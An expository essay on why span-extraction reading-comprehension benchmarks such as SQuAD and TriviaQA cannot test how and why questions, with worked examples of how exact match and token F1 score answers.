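# Why span-extraction question-answering benchmarks cannot test how and why questions, and what exact match and F1 measure

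## How span benchmarks ask and score questions

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of passages, questions and answers that researchers use to measure how well a computer system answers questions about a text. The system receives a passage and a question and returns an answer. A short program then compares this answer with one that a person chose in advance. Researchers combine the results from thousands of questions into a percentage, which they use to rank systems.

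SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA are well-known benchmarks of this kind. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (2016), has over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. TriviaQA (2017) pairs quiz questions with long web documents, and HotpotQA (2018) has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages. In all three, the answer is a few words long and nearly always appears in the supplied text, though HotpotQA also has some yes/no questions. The score depends on which words the system returns, so the benchmarks are cheap to run and two laboratories that score the same answers get the same number. But people often read to find out why something happened or how a thing works, and a test with short, copied answers may not measure that ability.

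### Spans and reference answers

Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, surveyed 60 datasets and sorted them by the form of the answer. Depending on the dataset, the system picks from a list of options, fills a gap in a sentence, says yes or no, writes freely, or extracts the answer from the passage. SQuAD has this last form, which they label extractive, and the system must find the characters where the answer starts and ends. In their example, a passage mentions that Rivera had been a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX. The question is which team he played for in that game, and the answer is characters 46 to 59, "Chicago Bears".

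An unbroken run of words like this is called a span. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a handout for students who had to build a SQuAD system, suggests imagining the model marking a span with a highlighter. A reference answer is one that the benchmark's makers store to compare with the model's answer. Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has at least three reference answers, from different people, because careful readers do not all highlight the same words.

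The average SQuAD passage has 137 tokens (words and punctuation marks), by the count of Dzendzik and colleagues. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L(L+1)/2$ spans, so the right answer to any question about such a passage must be one of about 9,500 spans. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) chose this format deliberately. In *SQuAD*, they say an important benefit is that spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers, and they concede in the same passage that their questions are more constrained than the interpretative ones in advanced school examinations.

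In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) describe the same trade-off. Only the questions need to be written, and having so few possible answers makes it easier to define which ones are acceptable, but the questions can ask only about what the text directly contains. They find the format hard to use for questions about interpreting the facts in a text, an author's intentions, or anything a reader has to infer.

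### Facts, quantities, mechanisms, procedures

Researchers commonly split questions into factoid and non-factoid. The answer to a factoid question is a name, date, number or short phrase. Dzendzik and colleagues give who, where, what and when as the usual factoid words, and how and why as the non-factoid ones. Breja and Jain (2019), in *A Survey on Why-Type Question Answering Systems*, make the same distinction and add that a non-factoid answer may range from a sentence to a whole document, and that one question may have many answers. The split is still used in the *WildSEEK* (2026) guidelines for sorting user queries, which list "who is" and "when did" as signs of a factoid query, and "how to" and "why" as signs of an analytical one, which takes reasoning or synthesis beyond looking something up. For judging span benchmarks, the useful category is explanatory questions, which call for a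 cause, reason, mechanism or procedure.

A question's opening word is only a rough guide to the kind of question it is. The first example in the SQuAD paper, "What causes precipitation to fall?", is a causal question that begins with "what", and its answer is "gravity". "How" can introduce at least three kinds of request.

*Can Taxonomy Help?* (2021), which proposes a classification of questions, puts "How many students are in New York City public schools?" and "How old was Schwarzenegger when he won Mr. Universe?" under quantification, along with questions about weights, speeds and prices. These questions call for a number, which is either in the passage or not. The paper rightly puts "How do the BBC's non-domestic channels generate revenue?" under mechanism. A mechanism has parts that act on one another, so an answer that lists the parts but gets the connections wrong is wrong. *On the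 Evaluation of Answer-Agnostic Paragraph-level Multi-Question Generation* (2022) excludes "how much" and "how many" from the "how" class because ordinary how questions are about a process.

Some how questions come from people who want to do something. *Typed-RAG* (2025) puts these in a separate class for instruction questions, such as how to find a lodge to ask for membership, whose answers are steps towards a goal. Knowing the steps is different from understanding the mechanism. Someone can follow a bread recipe perfectly without knowing what yeast is, and understanding yeast doesn't guarantee a good loaf.

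The three requests also differ in the form of their answers. In *GooAQ* (2021), a large collection of questions with several types of answer, "how many" and "how much" are among the most common openings for questions with short answers, while "how to" is typical of questions answered with a list.

"Why" is also ambiguous, though less so. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates "how come" questions from "what for" questions. Planets are round because of physics, without anyone intending it, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. If someone asks one kind of question and gets an answer to the other, the answer can be true and still not tell them what they wanted to know.

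### Why one why question has several right answers

A further difficulty for any scheme that compares words with one stored answer is that the same "why" question can have different meanings, which need different answers. Bas van Fraassen illustrated this in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The person asking may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a bad answer to the first, since other fruit would also have satisfied his hunger.

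Van Fraassen concludes that a why question really has the form "why this, rather than that?" He calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. Speakers seldom state it because their listeners can usually tell what it is.

His full theory also lets context decide what sort of link between answer and fact counts as relevant, which is controversial. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that with no limit on such links, the position of the stars could "explain" the date of someone's death. Their objection doesn't affect the contrast class, which is the only part of the theory that matters for a benchmark. Even traditional theories can readily accept that people's interests determine which fact needs explaining, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out.

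Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson in which four very different answers may all be right. A physician attributes a death in a road accident to "multiple haemorrhage", a barrister to "negligence on the part of the driver", a carriage-builder to "a defect in the brakeblock construction", and a civic planner to "the presence of tall shrubbery at that turning". Van Fraassen thinks these answers cannot simply be added together, because each expert holds fixed what another varies. The planner, for example, takes the bad brakes as given and says that the crash still need not have happened.

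A span benchmark avoids this by taking the answer from the passage. One SQuAD question is "Why was Tesla returned to Gospic?", and the reference answer is "not having a residence permit". The passage gives only that reason for the police escort, so the answer is not in dispute. A biographer might also ask why the police acted in March 1879 and not earlier, or why they sent him to Gospic and not to a cell. These are why questions about the same event, but the benchmark can't include them if no span in the passage answers them.

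### Exact match and token F1, step by step

The official script for SQuAD 1.1 computes the benchmark's two scores, exact match and F1, in about forty lines of code. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, hosts a copy.

1. Normalise the system's answer and the reference answer: change everything to lower case, delete punctuation, delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduce any run of spaces to one.
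2. For exact match (EM), give 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 if they differ in any way.
3. For token F1, split both strings into words at the spaces and count the shared words. A word that occurs twice in one string and once in the other counts once.
4. Divide the number of shared words by the length of the system's answer to get precision, and by the length of the reference answer to get recall.
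5. Take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the strings share no word, the score is 0.
6. Do this for every reference answer to the question and keep the best EM and the best F1.
7. Average over all questions and multiply by 100. A question that the system skipped counts as 0.

Write $s$ for the number of shared words, $m$ for the length of the system's answer and $r$ for the length of the reference, all after normalisation. Then precision is $P = s/m$, recall is $R = s/r$, and

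$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{m+r}.$$

F1 is the number of words the two strings share, divided by the average length of the strings. No other property of the strings affects the score.

Rajpurkar and colleagues report that two of their annotators read the same paragraph, and one highlighted "monsoon trough" while the other highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, it has four words after normalisation removes "the". The answer has two words, both of which are in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. EM is 0 because the phrases differ. If the shorter phrase is the reference instead, precision and recall swap and F1 stays the same.

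Rajpurkar and colleagues treat the extra words as a non-essential phrase, and often they would be. On a causal question, though, a trough and the movement of a trough are different candidates for the cause. The Stanford handout compares "Einstein" with "Albert Einstein", which gets the same scores as the trough pair even though the omission there is harmless. The best-of-several rule is meant for such cases, and it gives the short answer full marks on both measures if just one annotator wrote "Einstein".

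Next, suppose that a system gives the complete reference answer and then goes on talking. All $r$ reference words are there, plus $k$ others. So $s = r$ and $m = r + k$, and the formula becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{2r+k}.$$

EM falls to 0 with the first added word. F1 falls more gradually, reaching one half when the added text is twice as long as the reference. For a three-word reference and a 40-word answer, $k$ is 37 and F1 is 6/43, or about 0.14. The score is the same whether the other 37 words are nonsense or a clear explanation of why the three are correct. Recall stays at 1, so the whole loss comes from precision, which here penalizes length.

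The same arithmetic gives some odd results on short strings.

| System's answer | Reference answer | Shared words | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| famine caused drought | drought caused famine | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| having a residence permit | not having a residence permit | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| he lacked the papers to live there | not having a residence permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
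| second largest | second-largest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the presence of tall shrubbery at that turning | negligence on the part of the driver | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

F1 treats each answer as a bag of words and ignores their order, so an answer that swaps cause and effect gets full F1, although EM gives it no credit. The Tesla rows are worse, because the opposite of the truth scores 0.86 against the stored answer and a fair paraphrase of the truth scores zero. The hyphen row shows a quirk of the script, which deletes punctuation without leaving a space and so turns "second-largest" into the single word "secondlargest". The script also removes the "A" from "vitamin A" as if it were an article, which makes the answer an exact match for "vitamin". In the last row, two of Hanson's right answers share only the word "of".

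A system that can only copy will not produce most of these answers, because it cannot paraphrase or rearrange the words of a sentence. Those scoring failures matter when people apply the same measures to systems that write their own text, such as language models. However, "having a residence permit" is a span of the Tesla passage, and a copying system will select it if it starts one word too late. Dzendzik and colleagues conclude that this family of measures works well for well-defined answers but may not reflect performance where there are several ways to answer.

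### What copying rules out

The best-known statement of the problem is half a sentence in *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with paragraph-length answers. In reviewing earlier work, they wrote that an answer in an extractive dataset must be straightforward, since the system has to copy it from the evidence, "precluding most 'how' or 'why' type questions". They did not test this claim experimentally, but they counted the first question words in several datasets and reported average answer lengths.

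| Dataset | Why (%) | How (%) | Average answer (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| ELI5 | 44.8 | 27.1 | 130.6 |

SQuAD 2.0 is the 2018 version, which adds questions that the passage does not answer.

The contrast is stark, but the figures need some care. The ELI5 row contains an error of some sort, because its eight categories add up to about 112%. It hardly matters for the comparison: even if the whole excess of 12 points sits in the "why" and "how" columns, those two words still open about 60% of the questions. (The SQuAD row has the opposite fault and stops at about 97%.)

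The "how" counts also include "how many" questions, which inflates the figures for the span benchmarks. Dzendzik and colleagues recounted HotpotQA with "how old", "how much" and "how many" separated from other "how" questions. Those three make up 1.1% of the dataset, and all other "how" questions make up 0.6%, or about 630 of 105,000. Their totals are lower than those of Fan and colleagues, so the two teams must have counted somewhat differently, but about two-thirds of the "how" questions in the recount ask for a quantity or an age. For SQuAD, the closest check comes from *FQuAD* (2020), a French dataset built on the same plan. French has separate words for "how" and "how many", which open 6.8% and 5.6% of its questions respectively. If English SQuAD has the same mix, which is a guess, its share of "how" questions falls from 8.9% to about 5% when "how many" is excluded.

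The evidence is mixed on whether the copying rule keeps the share of "why" questions low. In *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice benchmark on long texts, the question writer can put an explanation into the options, and "why" accounts for 24.6% of questions, which suggests that the rule matters. But in MS MARCO, where people write answers to search queries in about a sentence, the share is only 1.7% in the table of Fan and colleagues, hardly more than in SQuAD. It is 1.45% across the 6.8 million questions that Dzendzik and colleagues counted, which leave out fill-in-the-gap datasets and queries not phrased as questions. Their counts for individual span benchmarks range from 0.1% in NewsQA, which uses news stories, to 15.7% in BiPaR, which uses novels, where characters' motives are often stated. The source of the texts and questions seems to matter at least as much as the rule that the answer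 be a span.

The claim holds up much better when it is about what a question can demand than when it is about how often a word appears, where it is weak. The stronger version is closer to how Rogers and colleagues put it, which is that the answer must already be in the text. A span benchmark can include a why question if the text gives the reason in one unbroken phrase, and the system's task is then to find that phrase. For example, the expected answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity", and a system that returns it scores 1 on both exact match and F1. A system that returns "Earth's gravity pulls the droplets down once they are too heavy to stay up" explains more, but scores 0 for exact match and 0.14 for F1.

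## SQuAD: answers as the shortest span in a paragraph

The answer "gravity" is one word long because of how Rajpurkar and colleagues collected their data. They ranked English Wikipedia articles by how heavily other articles link to them, drew 536 at random from the top 10,000, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. They then hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write questions about these paragraphs.

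Workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph to write and answer up to five questions. A worker who wrote all five had about 48 seconds for each question and its answer, including the time to read the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged hard questions in the workers' own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. Workers answered each question by highlighting "the smallest segment of the paragraph that answers the question".

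Other workers then answered the same questions for the development and test sets, the parts of the data reserved for measuring performance. They saw only the questions and the paragraphs, and had to select the shortest span that answered each question, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. If no span answered a question, they could submit it without selecting one. At least one worker did so for 2.6% of the questions.

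The dataset had 107,785 questions with answers, almost a hundred times as many as earlier hand-made collections. At that size, it mattered a great deal that spans were easy to score. The development set alone has over 10,000 questions, and few laboratories would have paid people to grade that many written answers every time they changed their system.

### Names, dates and a few clauses

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the answers in the development set by grammatical type, then scored both people and a simple baseline system on each type.

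| Answer type | Share (%) | Example | Human F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8.9 | 19 October 1512 | 93.9 | 72.1 |
| Other number | 10.9 | 12 | 92.9 | 62.5 |
| Person | 12.9 | Thomas Coke | 95.4 | 56.2 |
| Location | 4.4 | Germany | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Other named entity | 15.3 | ABC Sports | 92.6 | 52.2 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8 | property damage | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9 | second-largest | 86.8 | 37.9 |
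| Verb phrase | 5.5 | returned to Earth | 82.4 | 31.2 |
| Clause | 3.7 | to avoid trivialization | 84.5 | 34.3 |
| Other | 2.7 | quietly | 86.1 | 34.8 |

Dates, numbers and names make up 52.4% of the answers. Clauses and verb phrases, the natural forms for a reason or a process, make up 9.2%. These categories don't show how many answers are explanations, because a noun phrase such as "gravity" can explain something and a verb phrase such as "returned to Earth" may not.

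Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human scores by comparing one worker's answer to each question with the other workers' answers, as if a system had produced it. On the test set, exact match was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8, so for nearly a quarter of the questions, one person's answer was not identical to anyone else's.

The baseline, a logistic regression model, scored every candidate span on features such as its grammar and the words its sentence shared with the question. Its F1 fell from 72.1 on dates to 34.3 on clauses, while the human score fell by only about nine points. Much of the baseline's drop occurred because a paragraph usually contains only a few dates, most of them easy to spot, whereas a clause can start and end in many places. The drop is therefore weak evidence that explanations are hard for machines. The baseline picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and most of the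 difficulty lay in finding the exact span inside it.

### The four restrictions

In SQuAD, the copying that Fan and colleagues blamed for excluding how and why questions involves four separate restrictions: the answer must already be in the text, it must be one continuous span, it must be short enough for several people to agree on, and a program must score it by its words.

The precipitation passage illustrates what each restriction rules out. Its first sentence defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The passage then lists types of precipitation, from drizzle to hail. A sentence after the list describes how precipitation forms when small droplets collide with other drops or with ice crystals in a cloud and merge.

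Someone who asks what causes rain to fall may want to know why the drops come down while the cloud stays up. In van Fraassen's terms, the contrast is between falling and staying aloft. "Gravity" is then a poor answer, because gravity also pulls on the droplets in the cloud. The drops come down because they are larger. Air resistance slows tiny droplets so much that a light updraft can hold them up, but large drops fall too fast for that. The passage doesn't contain this explanation, so it can't be the answer to any SQuAD question about the passage.

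The passage does contain one part of that explanation, the merging of small droplets into larger ones. But the 13-word list of drizzle, sleet, graupel and so on comes between "gravity" and the merging, so any single span containing both would have to include the list. It is hard to tell how often this problem occurs. In *NewsQA* (2016), 5.68% of answers consisted of more than one span, often because the answer was a list. However, only about 0.1% of its questions are why questions, so the figure is weak evidence about explanations.

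The answer is "gravity" and not "falls under gravity" because "gravity" is shorter. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) limits one of its models to spans of at most ten words to save computation. SQuAD's answers are so short that this model could still, in principle, get about 95% of the questions right. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reports that the longest answer in the development set has 29 words.

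Without a rule like this, annotators would agree less often, and on why questions they may disagree about the reason itself as well as where the phrase ends. In *Discourse-based answering of why-questions*, Verberne, Boves and colleagues (2007) asked native speakers of English to write why questions about newspaper articles and answer them. One question was why researchers had analyzed changes in the concentration of two forms of oxygen. Two people answered "To compare temperatures over the last 10,000 years", and eight gave a different answer. Another question was why the businessman Christopher Whittle expected his new television channel to reach its target. Two people pointed to the 25 schools that were signing up every day, and two pointed to his success so far, which is in another part of the article. A benchmark that stores only one of these reasons will mark the other wrong.

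Scoring would still penalize long answers if a system could write its own, because extra words lower F1 whether or not they are copied from the paragraph.

The extractive format itself requires only that an answer be one continuous span of the text. SQuAD's answers are short because of the instructions given to its workers, and its evaluation script scores them by their words. Another extractive benchmark could allow longer answers and score them differently.

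### Reasons that fit in a span

The precipitation passage also contains a decent answer to a how question. "How does precipitation form?" could be answered with "smaller droplets coalesce via collision with other rain drops or ice crystals", an unbroken run of 12 words. SQuAD's rules allowed this answer, but the published question about that sentence is "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", and its answer is "within a cloud". A worker with 48 seconds and an instruction to highlight as little as possible would understandably ask where instead of how.

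Reasons can also fit the rules, as with the reason for Tesla's return to Gospic. The table's example of a clause, "to avoid trivialization", looks like the answer to another why question.

The study by Verberne and colleagues gives some idea of how often a text states the reason a reader asks for. They used seven *Wall Street Journal* articles of 350 to 550 words, from a collection in which linguists had marked how each piece of text relates to its neighbors, for example by giving a neighbor's purpose or cause, or by elaborating on it. For each of 336 why questions, they looked for the piece of text that expressed the fact being asked about, followed the marked relation to the neighboring piece, and checked whether that piece matched a reader's answer.

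The method found a correct answer to 195 of the 336 questions, or 58.0%. For another 55, the article contained both the fact and the reason, but no marked relation linked them. The article therefore contained the reason for 250 questions, or 74%. Some of the 55 would suit SQuAD well. For example, the sentence "Broken water lines and gas leaks hindered firefighters' efforts" answers "Why were firefighters hindered?", and the method failed only because the linguists had treated that sentence as a single piece.

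That share is probably too high for why questions in general, because Verberne and colleagues had asked for questions that another person could answer from the text. They also noticed that some people, required to write why questions, had reworded other kinds of questions to fit. Verberne's *Evaluating Answer Extraction for Why-QA using RST-annotated Wikipedia texts* avoided this problem by taking why questions that people had asked on answers.com and looking for the answers in fragments of Wikipedia. Finding the right text in a large collection is harder still. *Using Syntactic Information for Improving Why-Question Answering*, by Verberne, Boves and colleagues, set out to improve a system that retrieved a relevant answer for 73% of its test questions. In 41% of those cases, the system ranked no relevant answer in the top ten.

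Finding a stated reason takes some skill, even in the right article. The word "because" marked the answer to only 4.5% of the questions in the newspaper study, and "since" marked another 2.2%. The most common relation between a fact and its reason was elaboration, where the writer adds a sentence and the reader must infer that it gives the reason.

One of the study's failures involved an article about a man who chained his sago palms to iron stakes. This fact was linked to text about thieves stealing three palms from his home. Verberne and colleagues compared this text with the readers' answers and found that every reader had mentioned the man's goal, which was to protect his trees from thieves. The readers inferred this motive from the theft reported in the article.

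A reason stated in a text can be the wrong answer to a why question, as an example from *RACE* shows. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built this multiple-choice benchmark from English exams for Chinese students, partly because they thought that taking answers straight from the text limits the types of question. In one story, a young woman hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him that she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her. She then explains that she had already learned from signs her fiancé put on the envelope that he was well and had found work. The exam asks why she handed the letter back, and the correct option is that she already knew what was in it. The reason she gave the mailman, "She had no money to pay the postage", is one of the wrong options. Later in the story she does say that she doesn't need the letter, which is fairly close to the truth, but a reader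 has to see through her first reason to know that the later one is right.

### Datasets with long spans

Other datasets also copy their answers from a text but use longer passages. *NLQuAD*, by Soleimani, Monz and Worring, presents a dataset of questions that no short span can answer. Its questions are sub-headings from BBC news articles, and the answer to each is the text below the sub-heading. *Multilingual Non-Factoid Question Answering with Answer Paragraph Selection* (2024) describes a later dataset, also made from BBC articles, in several languages. It contrasts the factoid question "Who was the first Prime Minister of India?" with the question of how Jawaharlal Nehru became the first Prime Minister, which takes several sentences or paragraphs to answer.

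With answers this long, F1 has a new problem, and Soleimani and colleagues replaced it with a measure called intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the set of word positions that the system selects and $B$ is the set of positions in the reference answer, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the right answer is a paragraph of 100 words, and the system selects the next paragraph, also 100 words long. The two paragraphs might easily share 40 words, many of them words like "of", "in" and "was". F1 is then 80/200, or 0.40, for an answer from the wrong place. IoU is 0, because the two spans have no positions in common. IoU is therefore better than F1 for checking whether a system has found the right passage, but it only works if the system copies its answer from the text, since a freshly written answer has no position there.

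Goenaga, Atutxa and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing explanation in *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams*. They collected questions from the Spanish exam for doctors who want to enter specialist training, and commentaries in which doctors explain why one option is right and often why others are wrong. The system receives the clinical case, the question and the commentary, and must extract the part of the commentary that explains the correct answer. In their main public dataset, these spans average 32 words, about ten times as many as in SQuAD, because the annotators preferred whole sentences or subordinate clauses to shorter spans.

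In one case, a 30-year-old woman has found a lump in her breast, and the question is what her doctor should do. The reference answer, a sentence from the commentary, recommends starting with ultrasound for patients under 35 and adding mammography if there are signs of malignancy. This is a useful reason, but it leaves out why the cut-off is 35 and why ultrasound comes first, and the reader has to connect the rule to this patient's age.

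Goenaga and colleagues used the extractive format, with SQuAD's F1, to avoid paying medical experts to grade answers. The best score was 74.5 on commentaries by volunteer doctors and 87.0 on commentaries from a private academy, and a different model led on each. The researchers describe the academy's texts as more structured, often with explicit clues about which option a passage refers to. These clues plausibly account for some of the difference, though the two collections also differ in size and in their questions. If the clues do contribute, part of the score reflects how well a model uses them.

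In all these datasets, someone wrote the explanation before the system saw the question, and the system has to find the piece of text that gives the reason. This ability is useful, for example to a lawyer or doctor with a long file. But the journalist or doctor who wrote the text already decided which causes to mention, in what order, and how they connect. A span benchmark can therefore test whether a system finds a stated reason, but not whether it can compose an explanation itself.

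### What a high score required in 2017

A separate issue is how much understanding systems needed to answer the questions SQuAD did include. Most of the evidence comes from 2017, when the best systems were small neural networks trained mainly on SQuAD itself.

Lai and colleagues give a table, taken partly from earlier work, in which annotators sorted 1,000 SQuAD questions by what it takes to answer them. Matching the question's words with the text was enough for 39.8% of the questions, and another 34.3% paraphrased a single sentence. Only 20.5% required reasoning within or across sentences. The share for the school exams was 59.2%, but different people labeled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

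Weissenborn and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb of choosing a span of the right type that is close to words from the question. This rule seemed to describe much of what systems were doing. For example, one question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several buildings with dates, and answering only requires taking the date next to the church's name.

They then built a deliberately simple network called FastQA. Telling a basic version of the network whether each word in the passage also appeared in the question raised its F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, when the best single system on the leaderboard had 77.9. They checked some of its answers by hand and found that the rule of thumb accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. A careful reader would also pick the date next to the church, so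 the correct answers don't prove that the network was following the rule. The mistakes are better evidence, because there the rule and careful reading give different answers.

Jia and Liang tested this more directly by adding a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. They made the sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
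2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the real answer. Then try the remaining versions on the system and keep the one that does the most damage.

The added sentence doesn't change the right answer and would hardly mislead a person. Across 16 published systems, it lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because the test used the worst result out of up to five versions. With one version chosen at random, the human score was 89.2. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

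In one of Jia and Liang's examples, a system correctly answered the how question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" until they added the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption". It then answered "corruption", which is about the wrong country and isn't a way of doing something. The system had received full marks for giving a mechanism, apparently without representing the question as a request for one.

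Training on such sentences helped less than it first appeared to. One retrained system's score on the misleading paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it fell to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject certain names as answers.

### SQuAD 2.0 and afterwards

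Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, blamed these weaknesses partly on the fact that every question in the original dataset has an answer in the paragraph. A system could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. For SQuAD 2.0 they therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to look like the answerable questions and made sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. A system scores 1 on these questions if it declines to answer and 0 if it answers.

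The best system tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. A system that never answered would have scored 48.9 on the new test, because almost half of its questions had no answer. When people and systems wrongly answered unanswerable questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the tempting ones.

This was a better test of whether a text supports an answer, but it did not widen the range of explanations that SQuAD could test. If a paragraph leaves out the reason for something, the benchmark can now include a why question about it, but a system earns a point only by declining to answer and gets 0 if it works out the reason from general knowledge.

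Systems soon caught up, and *Two Kinds of Recall* (Goldberg, 2023) described models as "solving" SQuAD with very high accuracy, though it put the word in quotation marks. Goldberg gave a popular model trained on SQuAD 2.0 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, each of which named a person and where that person was educated. When asked "Who was educated?", the model replied that there was no answer in 611 cases, including "Evans was educated at Haverford College." Goldberg suggested that its training, which was meant to guard against distractors, may have made it reject text that resembles the question too closely. He presented the experiment as an anecdote, not a systematic study. He also gave 100 of the sentences to text-davinci-003, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which named the right person in 98 of them and gave the school instead in the other two.

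## TriviaQA: quiz questions whose answers are mostly names

SQuAD's question writers had the paragraph in front of them, which made it easy to reuse its words. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *TriviaQA* by taking existing questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The websites' contributors had never seen the documents a computer would later have to read.

Joshi and colleagues then collected documents from the web and Wikipedia. For the web, they entered each question into Bing, without its answer, and took the top ten pages, leaving out trivia sites. For Wikipedia, they used a program to pick out the people, places and things mentioned in each question, and added the articles about those. They then threw away every document that did not contain the answer string. This left 95,956 questions and about 660,000 documents, which average 2,895 words, about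 twenty times the length of a SQuAD paragraph. The unfiltered collection has 110,495 questions, so the filter seems to have removed about 13% of the questions as well.

### Distant supervision

Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document answers a question if it contains the answer string, and nobody read all the documents to check. Researchers call it distant supervision when a simple rule, rather than a person, labels the training data.

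The rule sometimes fails. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of World War II, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* only as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson passes the filter, although it does not mention the campaign.

To measure how often this happens, an annotator tried to answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from the web documents. The documents contained the answer for 79.7% and 75.4% of the questions, so the assumption fails for a fifth to a quarter of them. The test was fairly generous, because a document only had to contain enough facts to identify the answer. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A page that mentions only the founding of Salt Lake City is enough to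 answer "Brigham Young".

Even when a document contains the evidence for an answer, the answer can appear first in an unrelated passage. Swayamdipta, Parikh and Kwiatkowski (2017), in *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades*, give the example "Which US artist married Lee Krasner in 1945?" In Krasner's Wikipedia article, "Pollock" first appears in a remark about her changing style, some 3,000 words before the account of the wedding. Joshi and colleagues had trained their neural network on the first match in each document, while Swayamdipta and colleagues trained theirs on every match and got better scores. When a name recurs in a document, training on every match is more likely to include a sentence that helps answer the question.

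Distant supervision doesn't work for explanations, because an explanation has no fixed string to search for. Suppose a quiz site asked why raindrops fall while the cloud stays up, and stored the answer "large drops fall too fast for an updraft to hold them". Hardly any page contains exactly those words, even among pages that explain the matter perfectly, so the filter would discard all the documents, and the question with them. Searching for a keyword such as "updraft" would instead keep many pages about weather that never explain why the drops fall. A person or a language model could read each page and decide whether it explains this, but then the labels would come from a reader's judgment rather than a string search.

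### Three types of answer

Joshi and colleagues sorted the answers to a sample of questions into three types. The examples below come from *filtered trivia qa*, a copy of part of the dataset.

| Answer type | Share (%) | Example question | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia title | 92.85 | Which volcano in Tanzania is the highest mountain in Africa? | Kilimanjaro, Mount Kilimanjaro, Uhuru Peak and over twenty others |
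| Number | 4.17 | Which highway was Revisited in a classic 60s album by Bob Dylan? | 61, sixty-one |
| Free text | 2.98 | Which year's Olympics first had electric timing and loudspeaker announcements? (reworded) | In 1912, in Stockholm |

The paper gives the sample size as 200, but these percentages are impossible with 200 questions. They match 156, 7 and 5 out of 168. If those are the actual counts, the free-text share is based on five questions, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 7%.

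People, places and organizations make up 60% of the Wikipedia titles. The rest include common words such as "barber" and "soup", which are names only in a broad sense. A title can also answer a causal question, such as "What claimed the life of singer Kathleen Ferrier?", whose answer is "cancer". Like "gravity" in SQuAD, this answer names a cause without explaining how it had its effect.

### Alias lists

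TriviaQA uses SQuAD's exact match and F1, but it also accepts other names for an answer that has a Wikipedia article. These aliases seem to be alternative titles and misspellings that redirect to the same article. As in SQuAD, a system's answer is compared with each accepted answer and gets the highest score. If the answer is "Kilimanjaro", "Uhuru Peak" therefore scores 1 on exact match, even though the two names share no words.

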